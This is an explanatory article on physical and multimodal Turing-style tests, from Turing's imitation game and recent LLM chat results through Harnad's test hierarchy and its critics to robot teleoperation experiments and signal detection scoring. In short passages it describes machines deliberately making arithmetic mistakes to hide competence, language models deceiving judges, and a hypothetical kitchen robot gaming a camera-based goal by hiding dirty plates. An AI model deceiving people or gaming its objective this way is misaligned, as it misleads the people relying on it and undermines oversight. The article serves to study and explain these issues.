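# Physical and multimodal Turing-style tests of AI: what they show about reliability, intentions and control

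## What is a physically situated or multimodal test of AI?

In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game", in which all questions and answers were typed. Physical and multimodal tests of AI go beyond typed text. Some add a voice or a face on a screen. Others give the machine a robot body, or drop the guessing and have the machine do tasks in a real room. The results help show how human a machine seems and how well it acts in the world, but a pass can also lead people to conclude more than that, such as that the machine is dependable or will stop when told to.

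### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and must say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though this helps little because the man can also claim to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, which is simpler, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and a judge decides which one is.

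The judge may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the candidate declines), a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The candidate takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. So even in Turing's original test, playing well required a machine to hide some of its competence.

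In Turing's test, candidates can brag about their strength or looks, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing wanted the messages typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that tone of voice would not influence the interrogator. His broader reason for this format was that it separates a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and no more reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

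Turing took the same line on teaching a machine. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, but the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, persuaded him that teaching needs only some form of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Still, on the last page of his paper he suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought both this and the more abstract approach of starting with chess were worth trying.

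Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of a personalised imitation game, points out that these numbers are part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion for passing the test.

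### Where text-only testing stands

No machine came close to passing the Turing test until large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a two-party format, in which the judge talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Turing's three-party format is harder for the machine because the judge compares it with a real person rather than a mental picture of one.

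Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the harder version with 284 participants, 126 of them psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 of them recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human candidate. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote to both candidates for up to five minutes, and then chose the one that seemed human. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the judge, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human at these rates:

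| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if judges took it for the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Both models with the persona met that standard in both groups. Inattentive judges might pass any machine, so the test included ELIZA as a check. Judges identified it well above chance, which shows that they could tell some machines from people. Turing's forecast sets a much lower standard, under which judges need to be wrong only 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA met it overall even without the persona.

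Five minutes is short, so the same researchers ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Even with the extra time, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Newer work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish because the researchers expected a smaller language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 judges could not decide. The model therefore passed under the rule the researchers had registered in advance. But with only 33 decided verdicts, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so judges who could spot the machine somewhat better than chance could have produced the same result. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate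 a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) was much larger, with 72,191 short tests and 1,916 human judges. Three of its six tasks concern vision, such as estimating colours and predicting where a person will look, so they extend the method beyond conversation.

The judges in San Diego and on Prolific responded mostly to the candidates' manner. They made small talk in 61% of games and tried questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reason they gave most often for a verdict was linguistic style. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a candidate fits the judge's idea of a human, which would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This is in one sense a failure of imitation, since judges who could detect no difference would have split evenly, whereas these judges noticed a difference but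 misjudged which candidate was human.

Automatic judges can detect differences between humans and AI that human judges often miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 77.9%, and the commercial detector GPTZero in 89.4%. The researchers acknowledge that some of that lead may come from newer systems having seen text by the older models in training. Even so, a claim that an AI is "indistinguishable from a human" needs to specify who or what is judging. The published results support the claim for ordinary people chatting for five or fifteen minutes.

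### Four terms and two families of test

All the tests so far are behavioural, meaning they use only what a system does, not how it works inside. A driving test is a familiar example, since the examiner watches the driving and has no access to the learner's brain. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, contrasts this "black-box" approach with "white-box" evaluation, in which engineers inspect the program and work out what it will do. He notes that white-box evaluation gets harder as systems grow more complex. Turing expected this difficulty, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

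A test is multimodal when it uses more than one channel, such as text, speech, images, gesture or touch. A video call is multimodal because the caller hears a voice and sees a face. Speech also carries more than words, so researchers have built speech-to-speech versions of Turing's game, such as *Human or Machine?* (2026).

An embodied system has a physical or simulated body, with sensors and the means to act. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied, and so is a computer-controlled character in a video game. Only the vacuum cleaner is also physically situated, meaning that it acts in a real place, where actions have physical effects and time keeps passing. At a busy junction, for example, traffic keeps moving while a driver thinks, and a collision can't be undone. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly defines physical AI as systems that perceive,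 model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. A typed conversation also involves feedback, but a two-second delay in a chatbot's reply usually does no damage.

The tests that go beyond text fall into two families, and they answer different questions.

One family of tests keeps Turing's question of whether people can tell the machine from a human. Hernández-Orallo lists an early example, the BotPrize, a contest over how believable computer-controlled players are in a video game. The question is harder to apply to a robot, because anyone can see that it is a machine. For such cases, Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, suggest asking who is behind the agent's decisions. Judges can try to tell, for example, whether a delivery robot on the pavement is running on its own software or a person in an office is steering it (teleoperation). Sometimes it is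 both, as with a vehicle that drives itself most of the time while a remote supervisor occasionally takes over.

Tests in the other family measure whether a machine can do a physical job, such as folding laundry or crossing rough ground, without requiring it to deceive anyone. Some of these are also called Turing tests, which causes some confusion. For example, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and artificial neural networks, describes an "embodied Turing test" in which machines have to match the skill of living creatures in sensing and moving. Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to match everything a human can do in the world, covers both families.

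### Five claims that a pass is taken to support

When a machine passes either kind of test, people may draw any of five separate conclusions: that it seems human, that it is competent, that it is reliable, that it has certain intentions, or that people can control it. For a household robot that talks with the family, clears the table and loads the dishwasher, each of these can be true while the next is false.

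Suppose visitors chat with the robot and become convinced that a person is operating it remotely. The conversation didn't test its grip, so it might still drop a stack of plates that someone hands it. Text experiments already show that sounding like a person is only loosely connected to being able to do things. In those experiments, judges picked GPT-4o as the human no more often than ELIZA, a far cruder program.

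Now give the robot a better hand. In a demonstration it loads the dishwasher neatly, so it is competent at the job. Whether it is reliable, meaning how probable it is to work without failure over a stated amount of use in stated conditions, depends on what the family owns and how often it eats. Hernández-Orallo gives the usual way of scoring a system $\pi$ on a set of tasks $M$, which is to average its expected result $R$ on each task $\mu$, weighted by how probable that task is:

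$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Suppose the robot places 99% of plates safely but only 40% of wine glasses, and one item in twenty is a glass. Its average is about 96%, but its worst-case score, the lowest across the tasks, is 40%. If the family gives a party and half the items are glasses, the average falls to about 70%, although the robot has not changed. Engineers call such a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use a distribution shift. Even with the usual mix of items, a 96% success rate means the robot will get through a load of twenty without a breakage less than half the time, if the failures are independent.

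Now suppose the engineers fix the problem with the glasses, and the robot works for a year without an accident. The family says the robot wants to keep the kitchen clean, but its makers may have trained it to make the sink look empty to the camera above the tap. Both aims lead to the same behaviour while the dishwasher has room. One evening the dishwasher is full, and the robot puts the dirty plates back in the cupboard. Its year without accidents was good evidence of how it would behave on ordinary evenings, but not of which aim it had.

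The imitation game has a similar problem. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and adds that they seem to be very good at it. The result shows that the models can deceive, but the researchers' prompt told them to convince the judge that they were human, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would deceive anyone without such an instruction.

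Finally, the family might be unable to control the robot even if it had exactly the intentions they hope for. Suppose it aims to clean the kitchen without anybody getting hurt. It is carrying a pan of hot oil when a toddler runs in. The father shouts "stop", but the extractor fan drowns him out, and the only off switch cuts power to the arms, which would drop the pan. Controllability is people's ability to stop a system, redirect it and keep it within set limits. It depends on the robot's aims, but also on microphones, switches and what the arms do when the power goes. A machine can also be reliable and controllable without having intentions or passing for a person. The dishwasher runs for years and stops when someone opens the door.

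## Why would a test of intelligence need a body?

Turing left bodies out of his game because he thought that looks and physical strength had no bearing on whether a machine could think. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed about looks, but argued in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) that a fair test needs a robot, because people do much more with their minds than hold conversations. To pass his Total Turing Test, a machine must do everything people can do in the real world, so much like a person that nobody could tell the difference.

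### Harnad's argument

Harnad first defends Turing, starting from what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so we judge by behaviour whether that person has one. After decades of letters from a pen pal, most people would be sure the pen pal had a mind, even if they had never met. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change that judgement merely on learning that the letters came from a machine.

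Harnad thinks the test should cover more behaviour than Turing proposed. Besides conversing, people recognise objects, pick them up and use them, and a typed conversation tests none of this directly. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) gives the example of a birthday letter with a flower inside. A computer that receives only text can't tell what colour the flower is, or even that there is one. Many current models accept photographs and could name the colour from one, but a test that includes photographs is no longer text-only.

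The next claim is about how words get their meaning. Someone who tries to learn a language only from a dictionary in that language can't learn what the words mean, because every definition leads to more words they don't know. They need to connect some of the words to things. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. A person who uses the word "flower" can also pick out flowers and put them in a vase. In a computer, the word is a string of symbols, and its meaning comes from the people who read it. Harnad proposes grounding a machine's symbols in its ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for. He doesn't think attaching a camera to a computer would be enough.

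Harnad's last premise is that the more a machine has to do, the fewer designs will work, and the more likely it is that a successful design resembles a real mind. Engineers can build a chess-playing machine in many ways, most of which have little to do with how a mind works. He compares this to devising laws of motion that cover only some objects in some situations, where any number of wrong laws would fit.

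Recent evidence bears mainly on the claim about meaning. In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about the world without ever having encountered an object. He pointed out that many animals can act without language, but he knew of no species that has language and can't act. Yet LLaMA-3.1-405B, which works only with text, passed in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Either a convincing short conversation doesn't require grounding, or a model can get enough grounding from text that people with bodies wrote.

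Harnad would not count those games as passes. In his version the machine has to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, with any number of people, and he dismisses talk of percentages as "numerology". No experiment could complete such a test, so his standard works better as a research goal. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes one camp that thinks current language models have passed the Turing test and are showing signs of intelligence, another that thinks they have passed without being intelligent, and a third that thinks they haven't passed.

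### The levels from t1 to T5

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges tests in a hierarchy, in which each level requires a closer match with people:

| Level | What the machine has to match | What the level adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t1 | A fragment of human ability | The starting point ("t" stands for "toy") | A chess program |
| T2 | Everything people can do by exchanging text | The full range of language, for a lifetime | A computer pen pal |
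| T3 | Everything people can do with their bodies as well | Seeing, moving, handling things, facial expression | A robot friend with silicon chips in its head |
| T4 | The way the body works inside | Working equivalents of nerves and organs, in synthetic materials | A robot that could swap organs with a person |
| T5 | Every physical respect | The same molecules | An artificial human of real flesh and blood |

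The Total Turing Test is T3, which Michael Zillich later adapted for actual robots. Harnad wrote in 2001 that all research was still at t1.

Harnad settles on T3 because he thinks the levels below it require too little and the levels above it too much. Some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind and others not, but nobody knows which, so T4 might fail a machine over something irrelevant. To support this, he imagines you discovering that nine close friends, whom you have known for forty years, are all man-made. Three match people only in what they do, and don't bleed when cut. Three have working equivalents of human organs made of synthetic materials, and three consist of the same molecules as you. He asks which of the nine should lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none.

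If Harnad is right about the answer, people already treat T3 as sufficient in practice. But most people would refuse to take away the rights of a friend of forty years even if they seriously doubted that the friend had a mind, so the example may show loyalty or caution rather than a belief about minds. In *The Convergence Argument in Mind-Modelling*, Harnad (1994) accepts that even a machine with every human capacity might have no mind.

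### The Chinese Room and the robot reply

Harnad's case against T2 relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he has no idea what the stories are about. He concludes that running a program can't be enough, by itself, for understanding. (The philosopher Ned Block attacked behavioural tests with a different imaginary machine, one that looks up every reply in a vast table.)

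Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to researchers at Yale, is closer to Harnad's view. The reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The stories in Searle's example are about a man who orders a hamburger. A robot could see a hamburger and pick it up, so its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for.

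Searle first points out that this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols, since it adds a causal connection to the world. He then imagines his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sends out drive the motors in the arms and legs. He doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and understands no more than he did.

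Harnad thinks the Chinese Room defeats T2 but not T3. Searle's method requires him to do everything that happens inside the machine and then report that he doesn't understand. He can do this with a program, because programs can run on any hardware, including a man with a rulebook. But a robot also needs sensors that turn light into signals, and a sensor is a physical device, not a program. If Searle receives only the signals, he doesn't see anything because he has left out part of the machine. If he does the sensors' work by looking at the objects himself, he does see.

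Searle and Harnad disagree about whether a robot's camera is part of the thinking system or only supplies its input. Searle's picture fits a robot whose camera sends numbers to a computer that does the rest. Harnad has in mind a robot in which sensing and thinking are too closely connected to separate. Harnad's argument shows that nobody can use Searle's method to check whether such a robot understands, but it gives no positive reason to believe that the robot does.

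Searle also considers a robot that behaves like a human across a wide range of situations. He agrees that people would find it irresistible to credit it with mental states, but says they should stop once they learn that a program explains its behaviour. For Searle, knowledge of a machine's insides can overturn the result of any behavioural test. Harnad's example of the nine friends suggests the opposite, because learning about their insides is supposed to change nothing.

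### Hauser's objections

In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), the philosopher Larry Hauser argues that Harnad's scepticism undermines Harnad's own test. Harnad says that only the machine itself could know whether it has a mind, and that he has no evidence of any mind but his own. Yet he also says T3 is a better test for minds than T2. Hauser asks how one test can be better than the other if neither provides any evidence of a mind.

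Harnad replied in 2001 that a pass can never be positive evidence of consciousness, but that a detectable difference from people can count against a machine, and that a robot gives judges more chances to find one. This makes his position consistent, but it also means that passing T3 shows only that a machine has survived a harder search for differences.

Hauser also poses a dilemma. If Harnad is right that language depends on the ability to act in the world, then any machine that passes T2 must have that ability, and T3 is unnecessary. If he is wrong, a machine could master language without being able to fetch a cup, and we could learn nothing about its language from its failure to fetch one.

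Harnad answers the first half by saying that researchers would still have to work out how to build the bodily abilities, even if T2 tested them only indirectly. For the second half, he falls back on Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a program that could pass T2 without any grounding would have no mind. In 1991 this was a backup argument for a case he thought unlikely. Text-only models have made it much more important, and anyone who rejects the Chinese Room now has less reason to insist on a body.

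Hauser also rejects Harnad's claim that sensors protect T3 from Searle's Chinese Room argument. People with blindsight, which is caused by brain damage, can correctly answer questions about objects they say they can't see. Searle could do the work of the robot's sensors in the same way, without consciously seeing anything. If blindsight counts as real seeing, then perhaps Searle understands Chinese without being aware of it, and the Chinese Room doesn't defeat T2 either. If it doesn't count, Searle can do everything the robot does without seeing, and T3 is as vulnerable as T2. Harnad replies that a body, unlike a program, can't be moved from one piece of hardware to another, but this doesn't address blindsight.

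Finally, Hauser objects that T3 threatens to rule out people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, along with every animal, because it requires sight, speech and movement in the same candidate. Harnad had answered in advance that science should explain the normal case first. Hauser doubts that there is a normal case, since no single person can do everything that people can do, and everyone has a poor sense of smell compared with a dog. In everyday life people use much smaller tests, such as concluding from a dog's behaviour that it wants to go out. This objection seriously weakens T3 as a requirement for having a mind, but it is less damaging to T3 as a target for scientists who want to explain the human mind, which was Harnad's main purpose.

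### French: the text test already tests the body

The psychologist Robert French thought that moving from T2 to T3 was pointless, because only a machine with a human body and a human life could pass T2. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) illustrates this with an imaginary committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Critics worry that someone might manage it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. The change makes no difference, because nobody could lift the first rock.

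French's evidence is a type of question he calls "subcognitive", which people answer from associations built up over a lifetime that they mostly can't explain. For example, people might rate "Flugly" from 1 to 10 as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, and then as a name for a teddy bear. French expects most people to find it awful for the actress and fine for the bear, perhaps because it sounds a bit like "fluffy" and "cuddly". Other questions concern bodily sensations. He asked people what holding cola in the mouth feels most like. The options included having a mouthful of cold soup and having a foot wake up after being asleep, and everyone he asked chose the foot.

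To use these questions in a test, the judge first puts a long list of them to a large random sample of people from the human candidate's population and records how their answers are distributed. She then asks both candidates the same questions and decides that the human is the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

Despite this dispute, French and Harnad both thought a machine would need a body to pass T2, and French accepted that engineers could not build human-like intelligence out of symbols alone. He denied only that the judge has to see the body. He also thought a machine that didn't look human would fail T3 immediately, whereas Harnad regarded looks as irrelevant.

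French's prediction now looks too strong. Stories and blogs mention that a pile of dry leaves makes a good hiding place for a child, even if, as he argued, no dictionary does. Language models train on such text, so a model may be able to answer many of his questions without ever having had a body. The published five-minute games don't settle whether he was right, because nobody compared the candidates' answers with a survey. The automatic judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* could usually tell humans from models, but they may have detected differences in writing style rather than in knowledge of having a body.

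French also concluded that the Turing test is a poor test of intelligence in general, because it measures how closely a candidate's life resembles the lives of people in a particular culture. This conclusion doesn't depend on his prediction. Someone born with eyes on their knees would give odd answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles, and could fail however clever they were. A test that also compares bodies directly would be even more biased towards humans.

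### Schweizer's "Truly Total" test

The philosopher Paul Schweizer argues in *The Truly Total Turing Test* that Harnad asked for too little. A robot that passes T3 might speak perfect English and shake hands at the right moment, but people invented both English and handshakes. Schweizer objects that T3 tests individual machines in a world whose languages and customs were created by a different kind of mind. He would test the kind of machine instead, by asking whether such machines could create languages and customs of their own.

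A group of robots on an island illustrates the difference. To pass T3, one of them has to get along with human visitors. To pass Schweizer's test, the robots would have to develop their own language and culture, comparable to those of humans. Whole communities create natural languages such as English, so the test applies to a kind of machine rather than to a single machine.

His objection applies especially to language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. A good conversation with one doesn't show how much of the intelligence belongs to the model and how much to the people who wrote the text. But nobody could run Schweizer's test in a laboratory session, because human languages and cultures took many generations to develop. The test also sets a standard that we don't apply to one another, since we credit a child with intelligence for learning English without asking whether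 children could have invented it.

### Comparing machines with animals

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an "embodied Turing test" that compares an artificial animal with its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues wanted to shift attention from language and games to the skills in sensing and moving that humans share with other animals. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop those skills, and they are still hard to build into machines.

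Harnad allowed that each species could have its own hierarchy of tests, so an artificial squirrel would fit into his scheme. But he thought the testing should end with humans, because we become less confident about minds as we move further from our own species. This mattered to him because he wanted to work out what it takes to have a mind. Zador and colleagues wanted neuroscience to help engineers build more capable AI, so it makes no difference to their purpose whether the artificial squirrel feels anything. Their test also gives engineers something to aim for long before they can match a human.

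These authors disagreed about minds, understanding and intelligence, but none of them offered a test as evidence that a machine is safe. T3 would be poor evidence of safety because people drop things, tell lies and refuse orders, so a machine that can do everything people do can do these things too. Harnad's example of the nine friends also makes control harder to justify, because if passing T3 gives a machine a claim to civil rights, it gives people a reason not to switch it off.

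## How is a test with a robot designed and scored?

Since anyone can see that a robot is a machine, judges usually have to decide whether a person or a program is controlling it. Researchers use the same robot in every round, but a program controls it in some rounds and a hidden person operates it remotely in others.

This makes the test possible, but it also changes what a pass means. The program is compared with a person who has to do everything through the robot's cameras, motors and loudspeaker, and who may be much clumsier than usual at tasks such as walking over and picking up a parcel. Judges may fail to tell the two apart because the program is good, or because the equipment makes the person worse.

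### Zillich's proposal

Michael Zillich, of the Vienna University of Technology, described such a test in *My Robot is Smarter than Your Robot*, a paper in Müller and Ayesh's conference volume *Revisiting Turing and his Test* (2012). Laboratories were showing off robots that could make pancakes, fetch beer or play pool, and Zillich complained that nobody could say which was smarter. He wanted to adapt Harnad's Total Turing Test to one task at a time, because engineers design robots for particular jobs.

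In Zillich's version, the judge gives the robot a task, such as fetching an object, and makes it harder by leaving cables on the floor, closing a glass door or having someone stand in the way. Sometimes the robot acts on its own, and sometimes a person operates it using the same sensor data. If the robot has only bumpers and a laser that measures distances, the operator gets only those readings. If judges can't tell whether the robot or a person is in control, Zillich counts the robot as intelligent at that task. The test would start in a simulation and finish in a real copy of the simulated rooms.

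Zillich proposed two scores. One is the percentage of runs in which the robot completes the task, which a computer can count. The other is the percentage of runs in which judges are wrong about who was in control. The scores measure competence separately from how human the robot seems. A robot that drove to its target faster and straighter than any operator could would do well on the first score and badly on the second. Zillich expected judges to recognize robots by their "stupid mistakes", such as staying stuck despite an obvious way out. He illustrated the scores with an imaginary robot and did not report an experiment.

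Giving the person and the machine the same sensors is fair, but it can set a low standard. Zillich concluded that advanced robot vacuum cleaners count as intelligent at cleaning, because a person steering one remotely would generally do no better. But that person can't use their own eyes and hands, and someone with a broom might clean the room much better.

He also suggested recording the operators' runs once and reusing them, which would save a lot of work. But a recorded operator can't respond to an obstacle the judge thinks of during the test, so the judge could use only obstacles that were there during the recording.

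### How design choices can spoil a result

A character's appearance can change the verdict even when the same kind of controller operates it. Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) proposed a one-minute test without words in *React to This (RTT)*. A character passes if most judges think a person is operating it. In their first trial, 20 people spent a minute with each of six on-screen characters, including a human figure, a robot, a penguin and a banana. Participants stood about 1.5 metres from a 55-inch television, according to *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (2024), an earlier paper on the same trial. A hidden operator controlled every character with their face and upper body, but the researchers told participants that all six were autonomous.

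Participants moved from side to side to see whether a character would follow them, pretended to poke or punch it, and tried to peel the banana. Afterwards, 8 of the 20 suspected that a person had operated at least one character, while 9 believed that all six were autonomous. Four people suspected the human figure. Nobody suspected the banana or the sixth character, a toilet, perhaps because people expected little of them.

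A person was operating all six, so real people failed the test the researchers designed for machines. The false description probably contributed a lot to this result. Because the trial included no autonomous character, it can't show whether participants could tell one from a character with a human operator. Zhang, Etesam and Lim recommend that future tests include both, preferably with the same appearance.

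Delay is also a problem because people interpret it in opposite ways. Two participants in the same trial thought quick reactions made a character seem more intelligent, but another took them as a sign that it was autonomous. A fourth thought the reaction times were too uniform to be human. Network problems added delays unrelated to the controller. In text tests, researchers often slow the program down to imitate typing, but a long pause may seem strange in a robot that speaks.

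Researchers have used two methods to give the human and the program a shared voice, which removes an obvious clue. In *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025), human operators typed their messages, and the same synthetic voice read out theirs and the program's. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), operators spoke through the robot, a Unitree G1 with a screen for a face, and the program used a cloned voice. The robot also reproduced the operator's facial expressions and gestures, so the program had to generate its own. The program has to do much more under the second method, but the first removes the tone and timing that make a person sound human.

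Judges who can ask questions probably have an advantage over those who only watch or read. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave students 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The original judges had been right 64.8% of the time, and the students were right 48.6%. The original judges came from social media, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the two groups. The original judges could also stop early when something gave the candidate away, which may be why students did worse on longer transcripts.

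A live judge can also choose revealing questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the report on the three-party games, judges did best when they said something strange or tried to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, though few did either. A judge facing a robot could step into its path or hand it an awkward object, which nobody watching a recording can do.

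A more demanding test can change the result for the same model. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) compared two text tests of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple test, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, they passed a quiz on the instructions, then chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes. Both people earned a bonus if the judge was right. Accuracy rose from 68% in the simple test to 93% in the enhanced one. When the model was prompted to imitate a person, accuracy rose from 44% to 71%.

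The researchers changed the length, the number of chats, the quiz and the bonus all at once, so we can't tell which change helped, and each group had only 29 to 41 people. In the simple test, the partner was always the model, so accuracy was just the percentage of people who answered "AI", and suspicious judges could have scored well without noticing anything. A stronger model may still pass a demanding test. GPT-4.5 passed one with five minutes and two chats side by side, although that test had no quiz or bonus.

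The evidence is mixed on whether people who know a lot about AI are better judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of judges' knowledge about language models or of how often they used chatbots. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users did better than less frequent users when asked to pick the AI's answer, but not when asked to pick the human's.

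Outdated knowledge may explain part of this. Many judges treated a long answer as a sign of AI, a clue that had worked well with GPT-4 but no longer worked with GPT-5. When picking the AI's answer, frequent users relied more on newer clues, such as dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. Experience may therefore help most when it is with the kind of system being tested.

### A robot concierge in Barcelona

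Hriscu and colleagues ran their test in a robotics laboratory in Barcelona with 34 people and IVO, a two-armed robot that can move around, grasp objects and talk. A program based on the language model GPT-4o-mini controlled IVO for 17 participants, and a human operator controlled it for the other 17. Participants knew the robot might be controlled by either one.

Each participant completed four rounds. In two, IVO acted as a concierge and answered questions about a university building from a document of invented facts. In the other two, the participant had a small package and decided whether to hand it over. In one round of each task, IVO stayed in place and moved only its arm, and in the other it approached the participant. After every round, the participant said whether the operator was a human or an AI and gave reasons.

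The robot's navigation and grasping software was the same under both operators. A human operator pressed a button to start an action, and the program sent a signal to start the same action. Participants could therefore learn little from how IVO moved or took the package, and the test compared mainly words. It is no surprise that accuracy was the same whether or not the robot moved around. (Experiments with the humanoid robot iCub, by contrast, have tested nonverbal behaviour.)

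Several features of the design may have made the human operators seem like machines. The operators had to type because speech recognition made too many errors in a pilot study. To match their speed, the researchers made the program wait one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character of input, or about 13 seconds for a 40-character question. Participants gave "response too slow" as a reason 90 times, and in 70 of those cases they had judged the operator to be an AI.

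The human operators also followed guidelines, which led some participants to suspect that someone had shaped the operators' behaviour to resemble an AI's. The operators were instructed to give accurate answers as a concierge and, in the package task, to gain the participant's trust and complete the delivery. In Turing's game, the human candidate instead tries to help the judge. Only two operators typed the human replies in the main experiment, and one of them worked with 12 of the 17 participants.

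The 34 participants made 136 judgments, of which 71 were correct:

| Who controlled the robot | Judged human | Judged AI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human operator | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Program | 15 | 53 | 68 |

Participants answered "AI" in 103 of 136 rounds, whereas random guessing would have produced that answer about half the time. They were right about the program 78% of the time and about the human operators 26% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing or from answering "AI" in every round.

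### Separating sensitivity from bias

Accuracy therefore depends on both how well judges can tell a person from a program and how willing they are to answer "human". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two separately. Jones and Bergen used it to recheck their judges' performance in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

The theory assumes that each round leaves the judge with an impression of how human the robot seemed. It also assumes that these impressions form two bell curves of the same width, one for human-operated rounds and one for program-operated rounds. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If the curves lie on top of each other, d′ is zero and the judge can't tell whether a human or a program is operating the robot.

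The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold. Bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to that threshold. A positive c means the judge needs a lot of convincing before answering "human".

Both numbers can be worked out from the verdicts. Let H be the share of human-operated rounds that judges called human, and F the share of program-operated rounds that they called human. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

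$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

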